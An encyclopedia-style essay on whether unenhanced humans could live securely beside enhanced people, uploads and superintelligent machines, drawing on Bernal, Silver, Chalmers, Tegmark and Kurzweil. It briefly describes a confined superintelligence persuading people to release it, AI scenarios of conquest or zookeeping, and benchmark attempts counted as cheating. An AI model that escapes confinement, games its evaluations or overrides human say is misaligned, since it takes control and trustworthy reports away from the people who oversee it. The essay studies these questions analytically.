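# Coexistence between enhanced and unenhanced populations

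## What would coexistence mean, and how could it end?

Coexistence between enhanced and unenhanced populations is a problem in philosophy and futures studies about whether people who remain roughly as humans are now could go on living securely beside far more capable beings. In a simple example, a farming town of ten thousand people lies in a river valley. Its inhabitants take antibiotics, wear glasses and die at about eighty-five. Thirty kilometres downstream, several million minds live and work in a group of buildings full of computers. Some of them are copies of people who grew up in the town. The buildings need the river for cooling, but the town owns the water rights under a contract. The minds could probably now break that contract, or persuade the town in an afternoon to give it up. They have done neither so far, and the problem is whether anything would keep them from doing so in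 the future.

Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities beyond their present limits. According to their collectively written FAQ, on the site *What is Transhumanism?*, one challenge for the future is to create a society in which beings of "vastly different orders of capabilities" can live together happily and peacefully.

### The two sides

Unenhanced people are humans whose abilities stay within the present human range, whatever ordinary medicine they use. Enhancement is any alteration, by genes, drugs, implants or other means, that takes some ability beyond that range. Because the definition depends on ability, a person with a pacemaker is unenhanced, while a person whose memory implant let her recite every page she had ever read would be enhanced. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or human minds and has abilities far outside the human range. *What is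 Transhumanism?* points out that the word does not imply that ordinary humans have vanished. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "transhuman" for moderately enhanced people, who fall between unenhanced people and posthumans.

An upload, also called an "emulation" or "em", is a working computer copy of a particular human brain. A machine successor is an artificial mind, not copied from a human, that takes over roles humans now hold. Here, "successors" means enhanced people, uploads and machine successors together, and is used where the same argument applies to each.

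Some transhumanists question the division between enhanced and unenhanced people. *What is Transhumanism?* predicts a continuum of differently modified people that overlaps with the unmodified. A transhumanist essayist on Gizmodo regrets having talked as if a clean break were coming, because such talk helps those who want to police who counts as human. The objection is fair for genes and drugs. It is weaker for uploads and machines, because there is a sharp line between minds that run entirely on a computer that can copy them and minds that don't.

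### The routes to a successor

Doctors can test several embryos and implant the one whose genes the parents prefer. Gene editing would instead change the DNA of a sperm, an egg or an early embryo. Children born through either method can pass the selected or edited genes to later generations, but they take about twenty years to grow up. Drugs and implants work on adults and show their effects much sooner, though today's implants mostly restore lost functions.

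Uploading would move a mind onto a computer. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes the method that many expect to come first. Technicians would freeze a brain, record layer by layer where the neurons lie and how they connect, and load the record into a program that simulates how neurons behave. The original brain would not survive. A gradual version would send tiny devices into a living brain. Each device would attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it, take its place and move on to the next, until nothing biological was left. A scan detailed enough to upload a mind without harming the brain would be better than either method, but Chalmers saw no technology for it on the horizon.

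Artificial intelligence does not start from a human brain. Chalmers takes the classic argument for its importance from the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at all intellectual tasks would therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. Chalmers roughly describes the resulting superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

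Uploads and machine successors are software, which may matter more to unenhanced people than how intelligent they are. A genetically edited child needs food and a long upbringing, and thinks at about the same speed as her neighbours. Software needs electricity and hardware, runs as fast as that hardware allows, and can copy itself, with everything it knows, in the time it takes to transfer a file. Given enough computers, an upload that doubled its numbers daily would have more than a billion copies after thirty days. Gifted humans would put pressure on their neighbours over decades, much as rich or well-educated groups do now, and existing institutions have some experience of that. Those institutions have no experience of an electorate that gains a billion voters in a month, or of workers who need to earn only enough to pay for their electricity.

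The two software routes are at very different stages. AI agents are usually measured by their 50% time horizon, the length of task, in time a human expert would need, at which an agent succeeds half the time. The measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by the non-profit research group METR. In June 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.3 hours, more than a working day, on the strictest scoring, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The figure passed 270 hours when METR counted as successes the attempts it had classed as cheating, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant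 to AI research had also become harder to measure. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained and mostly in software, while most jobs are messier.

Nobody has uploaded a human being, but in March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a replica of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses, driving a simulated body. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes the demonstration in some detail. The fly walks and grooms its antennae, but it cannot form a memory because the model lacks the rules by which a real brain's connections change with experience. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, some 700,000 times as many. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026), which follows the programmers who put fly brains into video games, states that this "is not mind uploading". On present evidence, the unenhanced will meet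 machine successors well before they meet uploads, and those successors may have no relatives among the unenhanced.

### Survival, security and a say

Coexistence between the two populations could mean any of three things. Survival means only that unenhanced people continue to exist in some numbers. Security means that they can count on their lives, homes and incomes from one year to the next. A say means that they decide at least their own affairs, including their laws, schools and rivers. Coexistence in the full sense needs all three, but a population can easily have some without the others. An animal in a good zoo survives and is fairly secure, but has no say in how it lives. A small free state beside an aggressive empire has a say but very little security.

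Chalmers describes four possible outcomes for humans once machines surpass them: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. Under inferiority, they share a world in which humans are inferior. Under integration, humans become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by uploading and then enhancing the upload. Isolation and inferiority could both count as coexistence. Extinction could not, and neither could integration if everyone integrated, since no unenhanced people would remain.

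Chalmers nonetheless prefers integration. He compares isolation to a cultural isolationism that blinds itself to progress elsewhere. Inferiority, he writes, "may be unworkable", because the machines will almost certainly function enormously faster than people, and it threatens to make human lives much less significant. These reasons matter less to a person who is content as she is than to someone deciding what to become. The argument from speed also seems to show only that humans could not be the machines' peers, not that they could not be safe. Chalmers allows that inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above all else.

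The physicist Max Tegmark divides the possibilities more finely in his book *Life 3.0*, into twelve scenarios that Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises for the Future of Life Institute. Judged by the three promises, they come out as follows:

| Scenario | What happens | Is it coexistence? |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences | Yes, while the property rights hold |
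| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live on a guaranteed income, without private property | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | One superintelligence blocks all others and otherwise interferes as little as it can | Yes, with cyborgs and simple robots |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it produces | While the confinement lasts, on the controllers' terms |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Survival and security without a say |
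| Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people and leaves them feeling in control | Survival and security, with a say that is partly illusion |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate | Survival only |
| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humans | No |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who look on them as worthy heirs | No |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research | No superintelligence to live beside |
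| Reversion | Society gives up modern technology | No superintelligence to live beside |
| Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out first | No |

Innovation Vista's summary of the book classifies the zookeeper scenario as peaceful coexistence because the AI is friendly. Humans in that scenario coexist with the AI in the sense that giant pandas coexist with the staff of a breeding centre. In the enslaved god scenario, some humans still have a say, but it is doubtful that they could keep the AI confined. Chalmers argues that a confined system is useless unless it can affect the people outside, and that a superintelligence that understands human psychology will work out what to communicate to get itself released. That leaves few scenarios, such as the libertarian utopia, in which unenhanced people live beside much stronger minds with no machine ruling over everyone. The egalitarian utopia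 includes uploads, but according to Innovation Vista, it avoids superintelligence because nobody has an incentive to build one.

### Four endings

Coexistence could end in elimination, with the successors killing the unenhanced or destroying what they live on. This could happen in a war, or because the unenhanced are in the way of something the successors want to do. Tegmark's "descendants" scenario is a mild form of elimination, in which people die out gracefully and are proud of what replaces them.

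Coexistence could also end through impoverishment, even if no one attacks the townspeople or wishes them harm. They could keep all their legal rights while millions of software minds compete with them for land and energy and do the town's work for less. The townspeople's incomes would then fall towards the subsistence level, the income at which a being can just keep itself alive or running. If incomes fell below that level, the population would shrink.

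Nobody goes hungry in absorption either. Each year some of the young enhance themselves or upload, or parents choose enhancement for their children, and eventually the last unenhanced inhabitant dies peacefully. It is hard to say who has been wronged. Whether anything has been lost depends partly on whether an upload is conscious, a question Chalmers treats at length. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can have experiences, while functionalists hold that anything with the right organisation can, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Chalmers sides with the functionalists, but grants that no one knows how either a brain or silicon could produce experience. If the biological theorists are right, the residents of a town that uploads itself all die, and the ending that seemed gentlest is an accidental form of elimination.

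Finally, the unenhanced might survive as wards, fed and protected by successors who make every important decision. People disagree about whether this would count as an end to coexistence. In Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship scenario, most inhabitants are pleased with the arrangement. But wards would have no way to object if their guardians changed their minds, so even their survival would depend on the guardians' intentions.

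One ending can lead to another. For example, rents might rise until the young upload to earn a living, while the old stay behind on an allowance. The endings are still worth distinguishing, because a remedy for one often doesn't work for another. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* separates two fears, that becoming posthuman might be degrading in itself and that posthumans might threaten "ordinary" humans, and argues that both are partly unfounded. Police and treaties might help a good deal with the threat to ordinary humans, which covers the other three endings, but they would do nothing to calm the fear of degradation, which is about absorption.

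### Whose years?

How long coexistence must last to count as a success depends on whose time is measured. *What is Transhumanism?* explains that an upload running a thousand times as fast as a biological brain would perceive the world as slowed a thousandfold and think a thousand times as many thoughts in a given interval. A society of such uploads would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Three months of debate would take it a little over two hours, so it could adopt a new constitution between the morning and afternoon sessions of an unenhanced town council. If the two signed a water contract for fifty calendar years, the uploads would have to keep it for what they experienced as fifty thousand years, roughly ten times the span of written history.

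Faster thinking would make the arrangement less stable if the risk of its being overturned builds up with subjective time. Let *p* be the chance that the successors overturn it in any one subjective year, and treat the years as independent. If the successors think *s* times as fast as humans, the chance that the arrangement lasts *T* calendar years is (1 − *p*)^(*sT*). If *p* is one in a thousand, which would be remarkably steady for a human state, and *s* is a thousand, the arrangement has a 37% chance of lasting one calendar year. For a 90% chance of lasting a century at that speed, *p* could be no higher than about one in a million.

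The gap in speed could also grow. Chalmers describes an argument from the researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky for what he calls a speed explosion. If computing speed doubles every two years of designers' work, and the designers themselves run on the computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, speed would pass every bound within four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit. Present systems are far from being a thousand times faster than people. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer steps.

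The calculation also assumes that danger grows with the amount of thinking the successors do, which is only partly true. Growing crops, pouring concrete and building power stations take about as long however fast the successors think, so a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human builder would spend most of its subjective time waiting for the work to finish. Founders who run as software also need not die, and they might change their minds less often per subjective year than human governments do. The danger depends largely on what the successors would have to do to break the arrangement. If they need only decide to, as with an allowance they pay out of goodwill, the danger grows with their subjective time. If they would first have to build something large, it grows at a rate closer to calendar time, and the town has longer to notice.

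## Would humanity divide into separate populations?

Enhancement might not divide humanity into separate groups. If it spread as spectacles and vaccines did, the whole population would change together, leaving no unenhanced group to coexist with. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal thought a split more likely than that comparison suggests. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), he gave about even odds to a transformation that would amount to one or more new human species.

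### Bernal's scientific class

Bernal observed that evolution rarely transforms a whole population: "more fish remain in the sea than ever came out of it". The new form expands beside the old one or at its expense. Bernal would have called this analogy overwhelming for an ordinary species, but humanity had recently become close to a single society, and he knew of no case in which a new type had arisen within one. A society can, however, produce another society, which begins as part of it and slowly becomes distinct.

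History seemed to be evidence against a lasting division. Ruling classes and dominant cultures have often looked permanently cut off from everyone else, but each time they fell or their advantages spread to most people. Bernal thought this happened because aristocrats differed only superficially from other people and were not advancing in a way that would have widened the gap.

Bernal thought a class of scientists that altered its own bodies would differ physically from other people, and that its research would keep increasing the difference. The research would have to continue, because a scientific ruling class that stopped extending its power over nature would "relapse into pedantry" and become an ordinary aristocracy. He had surgery in mind more than breeding. Changing the hereditary material might give humans as much variety as dogs or goldfish have, but the method was slow and limited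 to what flesh and blood could do. Surgeons would take someone who had lived sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body and move the brain into a short, rigid cylinder, with an artificial blood supply and nerves wired to instruments, mechanical limbs and, later, other brains. Perhaps a tenth of the world's population would choose this. The rest, living in peace and plenty, would leave the volunteers alone until the scale of the change frightened them, and by then they could no longer stop it.

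Bernal then described two forces that held humanity together. The first was science's dependence on people outside it. Laboratories were becoming more like factories, with more routine workers, and theory needed more first-rate minds than a small caste could supply. Until someone could tell "from the inspection of an infant or an ovum" that it would become a genius, science would have to educate everybody and recruit from everywhere. The second force was scientists' loyalty to humanity. Outside their work they were like their neighbours, and they would be as shocked as anyone to hear that they were founding a new species. They felt they were serving humanity even when they invented submarines or depth charges.

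He expected both forces to weaken. As their work became more important, scientists would control large funds of their own, and scientific corporations might turn into almost independent states whose experiments outsiders could not judge. People who spent their lives in such places would identify with the progress of science more than with a nation or with humanity. Meanwhile an education that ranked scientific values highest would leave everyone else less inclined to resist. (Bernal's preferred ending was for the altered to settle space and leave the Earth to the old humanity.)

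The part about loyalty is plausible, since people do come to identify with the institutions they work in. The part about dependence is weaker. Scientists with their own money would not have to seek grants, but they would still need workers, and Bernal himself expected the need for outside help to multiply many times. His altered humans would also have any children before the operation, so each generation of the new class would start in ordinary bodies, often with parents and friends who never left theirs. This makes the class closer to a priesthood than to a species, and to close itself off it would need a way to breed its own recruits.

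### Silver's two classes

In his book *Remaking Eden* (1997), Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, imagined the United States in 2350. About a tenth of the population are "GenRich", whose families have added synthetic genes over many generations. They run the economy, the media and the knowledge industries, while the other nine tenths, the "Naturals", do low-paid service work and manual labour. People from the two classes can still have children together but seldom do, partly because GenRich parents do not want their children to dilute an expensive genetic inheritance. Silver expected the classes to eventually become separate species, unable to interbreed and with no wish to.

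Unusual genes alone do not make a group a new species. According to Kornienko's *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* (2025), biologists often give the amount of genetic difference a smaller role than reproductive isolation, in which two groups that could have children together are kept from doing so, for example by distance or a change in courtship. The isolation must then last while mutations accumulate, normally for hundreds of thousands or millions of years. Human populations on different continents lived apart for many thousands of years and remained one species. Neanderthals split from the ancestors of living people about 500,000 years ago, and their DNA differs from ours at roughly three letters in every thousand, compared with one in a thousand between two living people. Neanderthals and modern humans still had fertile children together, and all populations outside Africa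 carry some Neanderthal DNA.

Kornienko guesses that editing might shorten the wait to a thousand years. At twenty-five years to a generation, that means forty generations in which almost no enhanced people marry unenhanced people. Finches in the Galápagos separated faster. Birds that arrived from another island bred with local birds, and the hybrids had such large beaks that the locals would not mate with them. Within two generations the hybrids were breeding only with one another. Enhanced people might likewise stop finding unenhanced people attractive. Kornienko grants that this could happen but doubts that any human class would avoid intermarriage without exception unless a totalitarian state policed its marriages.

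A clinic could also create a reproductive barrier on purpose, for instance by altering the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other. Parents would have no reason to want this, because their child would be unable to have children with most of the world. The barrier might also fail, because fertility clinics already inject sperm directly into eggs. That would bypass a failure of recognition, but it wouldn't overcome badly mismatched chromosomes.

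Kornienko adds that parents want different things for their children. Some would choose musical talent, others strength or the pushiness that suits Wall Street, so the enhanced would share no common set of genes that distinguished them from everyone else. This is a strong argument against the GenRich becoming a separate species, but a weaker one against their becoming a separate class, since people with different enhancements could still together own most of the country.

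### Choosing an embryo

Companies already sell the technique closest to Silver's forecast. Doctors have screened pregnancies for serious conditions for decades, and in most European countries they offer these tests especially to couples at higher risk (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). American start-ups have extended testing to polygenic scores, which add up thousands of small genetic effects to estimate a disease risk or a trait. The first commercial service for embryos appeared in 2019 (D'Agostino, 2026, *Optimized Offspring*). One of its successors, Nucleus Genomics, screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts height, body mass index and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

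In September 2026 Nucleus published estimates of how much embryo selection could raise IQ, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The company expects the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos from the same parents to differ by 14.3 IQ points. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of a random one would add about half that, 7.2 points. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that using the IQ predictor from a rival company, Herasight, would add six to nine points.

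The arithmetic behind such figures is short. Embryos of the same parents are siblings, and only half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among siblings. If a score explains a share *v* of the variation in intelligence, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15, the expected gain from taking the best of *n* embryos is

gain = 15 × √(*v*/2) × *k*,

where *k* is the average height, in standard deviations, of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. A critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, simulated 100,000 families on the same assumptions. Its author used a *v* of 14%, which a large study of siblings had suggested as the most that any score of this type could reach, and found a gain of six points. The scores then available explained 4.9%. Nucleus now reports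 about 19%, from tests on some 40,000 siblings.

| Share of variation explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (scores when the critic wrote) | 2.7 points | 3.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 14% (the critic's ceiling) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 19% (Nucleus, 2026) | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 14.0 |

Nucleus has exceeded the critic's ceiling, perhaps partly because short intelligence tests are noisy, which makes any polygenic score look less predictive than it is. Testing on siblings was in any case the right check. *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) notes that scores can explain up to 18% of differences in cognitive and educational outcomes, but that most studies compare unrelated people, whose genetic differences may be correlated with differences in upbringing. Embryos in the same dish do not differ in upbringing.

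These averages predict little about any one child. If siblings' IQs correlate at one half, a score that explains 19% of the differences among them picks the brighter of two embryos about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, found that Nucleus's evidence did not show that the company could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. It also objected to claims about height, eye colour and disease risk, and Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). No one has yet followed selected children to adulthood. The siblings in Nucleus's test had European ancestry, so the figures may not apply to families of other ancestries.

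A gain of seven points would put nobody outside the present human range. According to the critical essay, a person's score typically changes by eight points when they retake the test a month later. A clinic also cannot find Bernal's genius by inspecting an ovum. Repeated selection could have a much larger effect. If a family line took the best of ten in every generation, married only within lines that did the same, and never depleted its genetic variation, it would gain about 77 points in eleven generations, or roughly by Silver's date of 2350. The real gain would be smaller because selection uses up variation, but it would not be trivial.

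The outcome therefore depends largely on marriage. Suppose that a selecting class gains seven points per generation and that a share *m* of its couples include one partner from outside. Suppose also that the children of these mixed couples stay in the class and are selected too. A mixed couple passes on half of the class's lead, so the lead levels off at 14/*m* points. That is 14 points if every couple is mixed, and 28 points, or nearly two standard deviations, if half are. Intermarriage, which Kornienko relies on to prevent a new species, could still leave a considerable gap between classes.

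Price limits who can start screening embryos. By D'Agostino's figures, Orchid Health, another American company, charges $2,500 per embryo, and one cycle of in vitro fertilisation starts at around $15,000, so a cycle with ten embryos screened would cost about $40,000. Nucleus charges about the same for a package of treatment and screening. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening, and it places selection for height or intelligence outside reproductive medicine, but American companies still sell the service. For most couples who can conceive without help, having to go through fertility treatment may be a greater deterrent than the price.

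### Editing and implants

Selection can only choose among combinations of the parents' existing genes. Editing could add others, so the limits in the table do not apply to it. In June 2026 a team at Columbia University led by the geneticist Dieter Egli reported that it had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). The team used base editing, which changes individual letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Earlier experiments had cut both strands and damaged chromosomes, and the team wanted to show that base editing could avoid this damage. It changed two sites in the genome, and none of the embryos was carried to term.

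Two sites are very few for a trait that thousands of variants influence. Kornienko proposes that a separate species would differ by about six million DNA letters, twice the difference between two ordinary people. Egli considers the technique unready for reproduction, and Kornienko thinks making the older methods reliable enough for embryos may take many years. Kornienko also describes heritable editing as banned worldwide, so nobody can lawfully buy an edited child and there is no price to report.

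Companies are nonetheless interested in this research. Nucleus supported the Columbia work, and its chief clinical officer was a co-author. Sam Altman of OpenAI has backed Preventive, a start-up researching embryo editing. The gene-editing researcher Alexis Komor told *Scientific American* that the experiment was a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements", and pointed to the lack of strict American oversight. Private companies are paying for much of the advance in reproductive genetics, although Bernal thought an ordinary capitalist state was unlikely to let a scientific corporation grow rich and powerful enough to go its own way.

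Implants are closer to the route Bernal preferred, but they are the least developed for healthy people. Brain–computer interfaces pass signals between a brain and a machine. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) discusses surgically implanted versions for healthy users as a prospect. A healthy adult who wanted a better memory would have to accept brain surgery for an unproven benefit. There is no ordinary market for such operations, so they have no meaningful price to compare with that of an embryo test. Bernal foresaw this stage and conceded that the first surgically transformed people, though "better off than a dead man", might perform worse than healthy people.

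Children also would not inherit implants biologically. The daughter of a woman with an artificial memory would be born without one and would have to buy her own. Implants could create a rich and capable class, but parents could pass membership to their children only through money.

### Yesterday's children

In "Yesterday's Child" (*American Journal of Bioethics*, 2019), the philosopher Robert Sparrow disputed Silver's assumption that the enhanced would form a single group. If gene editing works and keeps improving, children born in later years will get better edits than those born before them. A person edited as an embryo cannot exchange her genome for a newer version. Her abilities may have been remarkable when her parents chose them, but by the time she is an adult, younger people will have overtaken her. Sparrow's main concern was how becoming obsolete in this way would affect people.

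His argument implies that humanity would divide into a series of cohorts, each more enhanced than the last. Unenhanced people would rank lowest, but the first enhanced generation would soon rank only slightly above them. A forty-year-old with old edits might have more in common with an unenhanced neighbour than with the newest graduates, especially if both neighbours were looking for work. It would then be hard for Silver's two parties to form, because most enhanced people would have a more enhanced cohort to fear.

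Embryo selection already gives a mild example. By the formula above, parents who chose the best of ten embryos with the scores available to the critic gained about 3.6 points, and parents who use Nucleus's scores gain about 7.1. The example also suggests the ladder might be short, because the gain grows with the square root of the variation explained. A score must explain four times as much variation to double the gain. Even a score that explained half of all variation in intelligence would add only about four more points.

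Editing has no such ceiling, but nobody can know how a new set of edits affects an adult mind until the first children to receive it grow up. Cautious parents might wait twenty years for that evidence, and cohorts would then follow one another at about the pace of ordinary generations. Older people would meanwhile keep their experience and property, as they do now. Sparrow's ladder is steep only if techniques improve much faster than children grow up and parents trust them before seeing how they affect adults.

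### Is there a line to cross?

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the bioethicist Nick Agar warned that radical enhancement would create an alien and threatening overclass, and he named the sociologist James Hughes among his opponents. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), Hughes replies that Agar's fear assumes a sharp break, while human enhancement comes in small steps. Fire, spectacles, vaccines, cochlear implants and weight-loss drugs each changed what a body could do, but none produced a species with interests of its own. A woman who receives a neural prosthesis for dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, still belongs to a family, votes and pays taxes. Hughes expects people to become enhanced one at a time, within families and through medical systems that a democracy can regulate.

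Hughes is right that any exact boundary between human and posthuman would be arbitrary, but two separate populations could still form. On a walk from Portugal to southern Italy, each village could once understand the next, yet someone from Lisbon and someone from Naples could not easily have talked. If the villages in between had emptied, a clear language border would have replaced the gradual change. Enhancement could work the same way if moderately altered people became rare because they or their children enhanced themselves further, while others stayed as they were.

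His examples also favour his case. Spectacles and vaccines are cheap, and people can start using them at almost any age. Embryo selection cannot benefit anyone already born, so someone who missed it can only use it for their children, and must pay $40,000 to do so. Kornienko expects prices to fall, as they have for most technologies. If they do, there will probably still be people all along the slope from unenhanced to enhanced. That might not hold if a government banned the techniques at home while its richest citizens bought them abroad.

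People can also be divided without any biological basis. Kornienko points out that racists have treated human groups as separate subspecies without any genetic reason, and that the public might regard edited people in the same way, whatever their genomes contained. Institutions can separate people just as effectively. Life expectancy is about ten years longer in South Korea than in the North, though the northern figures are unreliable, and a guarded border produced that gap within a lifetime. For the next few generations, social division is a more likely danger of genetic enhancement than biological division.

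### Minds that do not breed

Biologists' tests for a species hardly apply to software. Uploads reproduce by copying, so intermarriage cannot spread their advantages to the children of unenhanced people. Sparrow's ladder fits machines better than people in one respect, because new models can replace old ones within months. But it fails in another respect. Unlike an edited adult, who is stuck with her genome, an upload might move up the ladder because engineers can alter a running program.

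Hughes does not extend the continuity argument to artificial intelligence. He thinks Agar's warning applies in full to superintelligent machines, because they are "arriving all at once" and are opaque even to their makers. AI systems have in fact improved over years and through many versions, but the continuity argument relies on gradual change across a population, where everyone has a neighbour or cousin who is slightly more altered. Improvements to AI systems do not create that continuity because they leave the people around them unaltered.

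Uploads are an awkward middle case. Someone whose neurons were replaced with devices one by one, as Chalmers describes, would pass through every stage between biological and machine, keeping her memories and her relatives. Her own life would be continuous, but the population she joined would not be continuous with the one she left, because its members could be duplicated by the thousand on the day they arrived. Recruitment would be the only link between the two populations, as with Bernal's brains in cylinders, and uploads would have no practical need of recruits once they could meet their needs by copying the people they already had.

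Machine successors would not have even that bridge, and Bernal's two forces look weakest in their case. His scientists needed factory hands and had to search the whole population for talent, which gave ordinary people some hold over them. Machines that could do both the routine work and the research would free their owners, or themselves, from that need. Loyalty might survive, but Bernal's scientists were loyal because they grew up among people they resembled, whereas a machine would be loyal only if its makers had succeeded in making it so.

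## Would anyone remain unenhanced?

Absorption would end coexistence without violence, because unenhanced people or their children would choose enhancement. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted something close to this since the 1990s, although he expects a few people to hold out and the law to protect them.

### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil argued in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a species that invents technology will eventually invent computers, that computers will improve much faster than the species does, and that the species will then merge with them. In his forecast for 2099, software-based people vastly outnumber people who think with neurons, and nearly everyone with a biological brain has implants in it. People without implants cannot converse meaningfully with those who have them.

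Kurzweil calls the holdouts "mostly original substrate humans", or MOSHs, where the substrate is the material a mind runs on. He describes them through Molly, a fictional woman who moved her mind into software decades earlier. MOSHs have become hard to find, and nobody doing serious research is one. A movement called the Florence Manifesto has committed itself to staying MOSH, but Molly has heard one of its discussion leaders speak and is certain that the woman has at least one implant. "Grandfather legislation" protects those who remain. Kurzweil's only explanation for this law is the majority's reverence for its own past, so the majority could presumably repeal it if that reverence faded.

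Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) argues that few people would refuse enhancement because nobody would face a single choice between staying human and becoming a machine. Tiny robots would first help with digestion, then replace blood cells, and later make the heart and lungs unnecessary. People would keep their old organs until the new systems had proved reliable, then give them up as they gave up the typewriter and the horse and buggy. Kurzweil expected people to be more nonbiological than biological by the 2030s. His 2024 sequel is titled *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*.

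So far, machines have developed much closer to his timetable than the technology for merging with them. He thought digestive robots would be reasonably mature by the late 2020s, but they are still far from being available to the public. If this gap lasts, people will live beside superior machines for years before they can merge with any, and staying unenhanced during that time will take no resolve.

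### The dispute at Stanford

In April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Kurzweil's 1999 book and another by the roboticist Hans Moravec had framed the debate, as Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* explains. Some 700 to 800 people came. According to an attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), Hofstadter admitted to stacking the panel because he did not want to spend the day on whether machines could be conscious. The speakers therefore all took the prospect seriously already, though they disagreed about it.

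Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop the technology before it could replace anyone. He argued that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large teams, while engineered germs, self-copying machines and superintelligent robots would depend mainly on knowledge. He thought the only realistic answer was to stop developing them, which he called relinquishment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle replied that bad actors would get the technology anyway and that it could save lives, according to the notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000). Kurzweil mocked Joy with a spoof press release, but half an hour later he conceded that wholly unrestrained development was probably naive.

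In a talk transcribed on organism.earth, Moravec said the chance of stopping was "essentially zero". A firm with an even slightly better process grows at the expense of its rivals, so every firm has a reason to adopt the improvement. He recalled that American manufacturers facing Japanese competition in the late 1980s had the slogan "automate, emigrate, or evaporate".

Two other speakers doubted the forecast itself. John Holland, a pioneer of programs that evolve, did not believe that software was doubling in power every eighteen months as chips were. This is a weaker objection to AI now than it was in 2000, but it still applies to the merger, since faster chips do not make brain surgery safer. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, argued from biology in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that new species rarely replace old ones, because it is easier to find a new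 niche than to take an occupied one, and that most extinctions have other causes. Calculators, similarly, are better than people at arithmetic without being a threat to them.

Kelly's argument is about a rival displacing the old population through selection. It does not rule out absorption, in which the old population leaves its niche voluntarily. Kelly thought humans "far more likely to redefine ourselves than to disappear", and if everyone redefined themselves, no unenhanced people would remain.

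### Two applicants for one post

Moravec's argument about firms also applies to people. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally able and apply for the same job, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it. The money, risk and trouble of enhancement amount to a loss of 2. An enhanced applicant always beats an unenhanced one, and if both or neither are enhanced, each has a 50% chance. The table shows Ana's average result first and Ben's second.

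| | Ben stays as he is | Ben enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana stays as she is** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **Ana enhances** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Ben stays unenhanced, enhancing raises Ana's result from 5 to 8. If he enhances, enhancing raises hers from 0 to 3. Ben is in the same position, so both enhance and end with 3 each, when they could have had 5 each if neither had enhanced. Even if enhancement were free, they would end with 5 each, no better than if both had stayed unenhanced.

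They are worse off only because the advantage is purely relative. Let the job be worth *V*, let enhancement cost *c*, and let it also bring a benefit *b* that does not depend on beating anyone, such as better health. Ana then gains by enhancing, whatever Ben does, if

*V*/2 + *b* > *c*.

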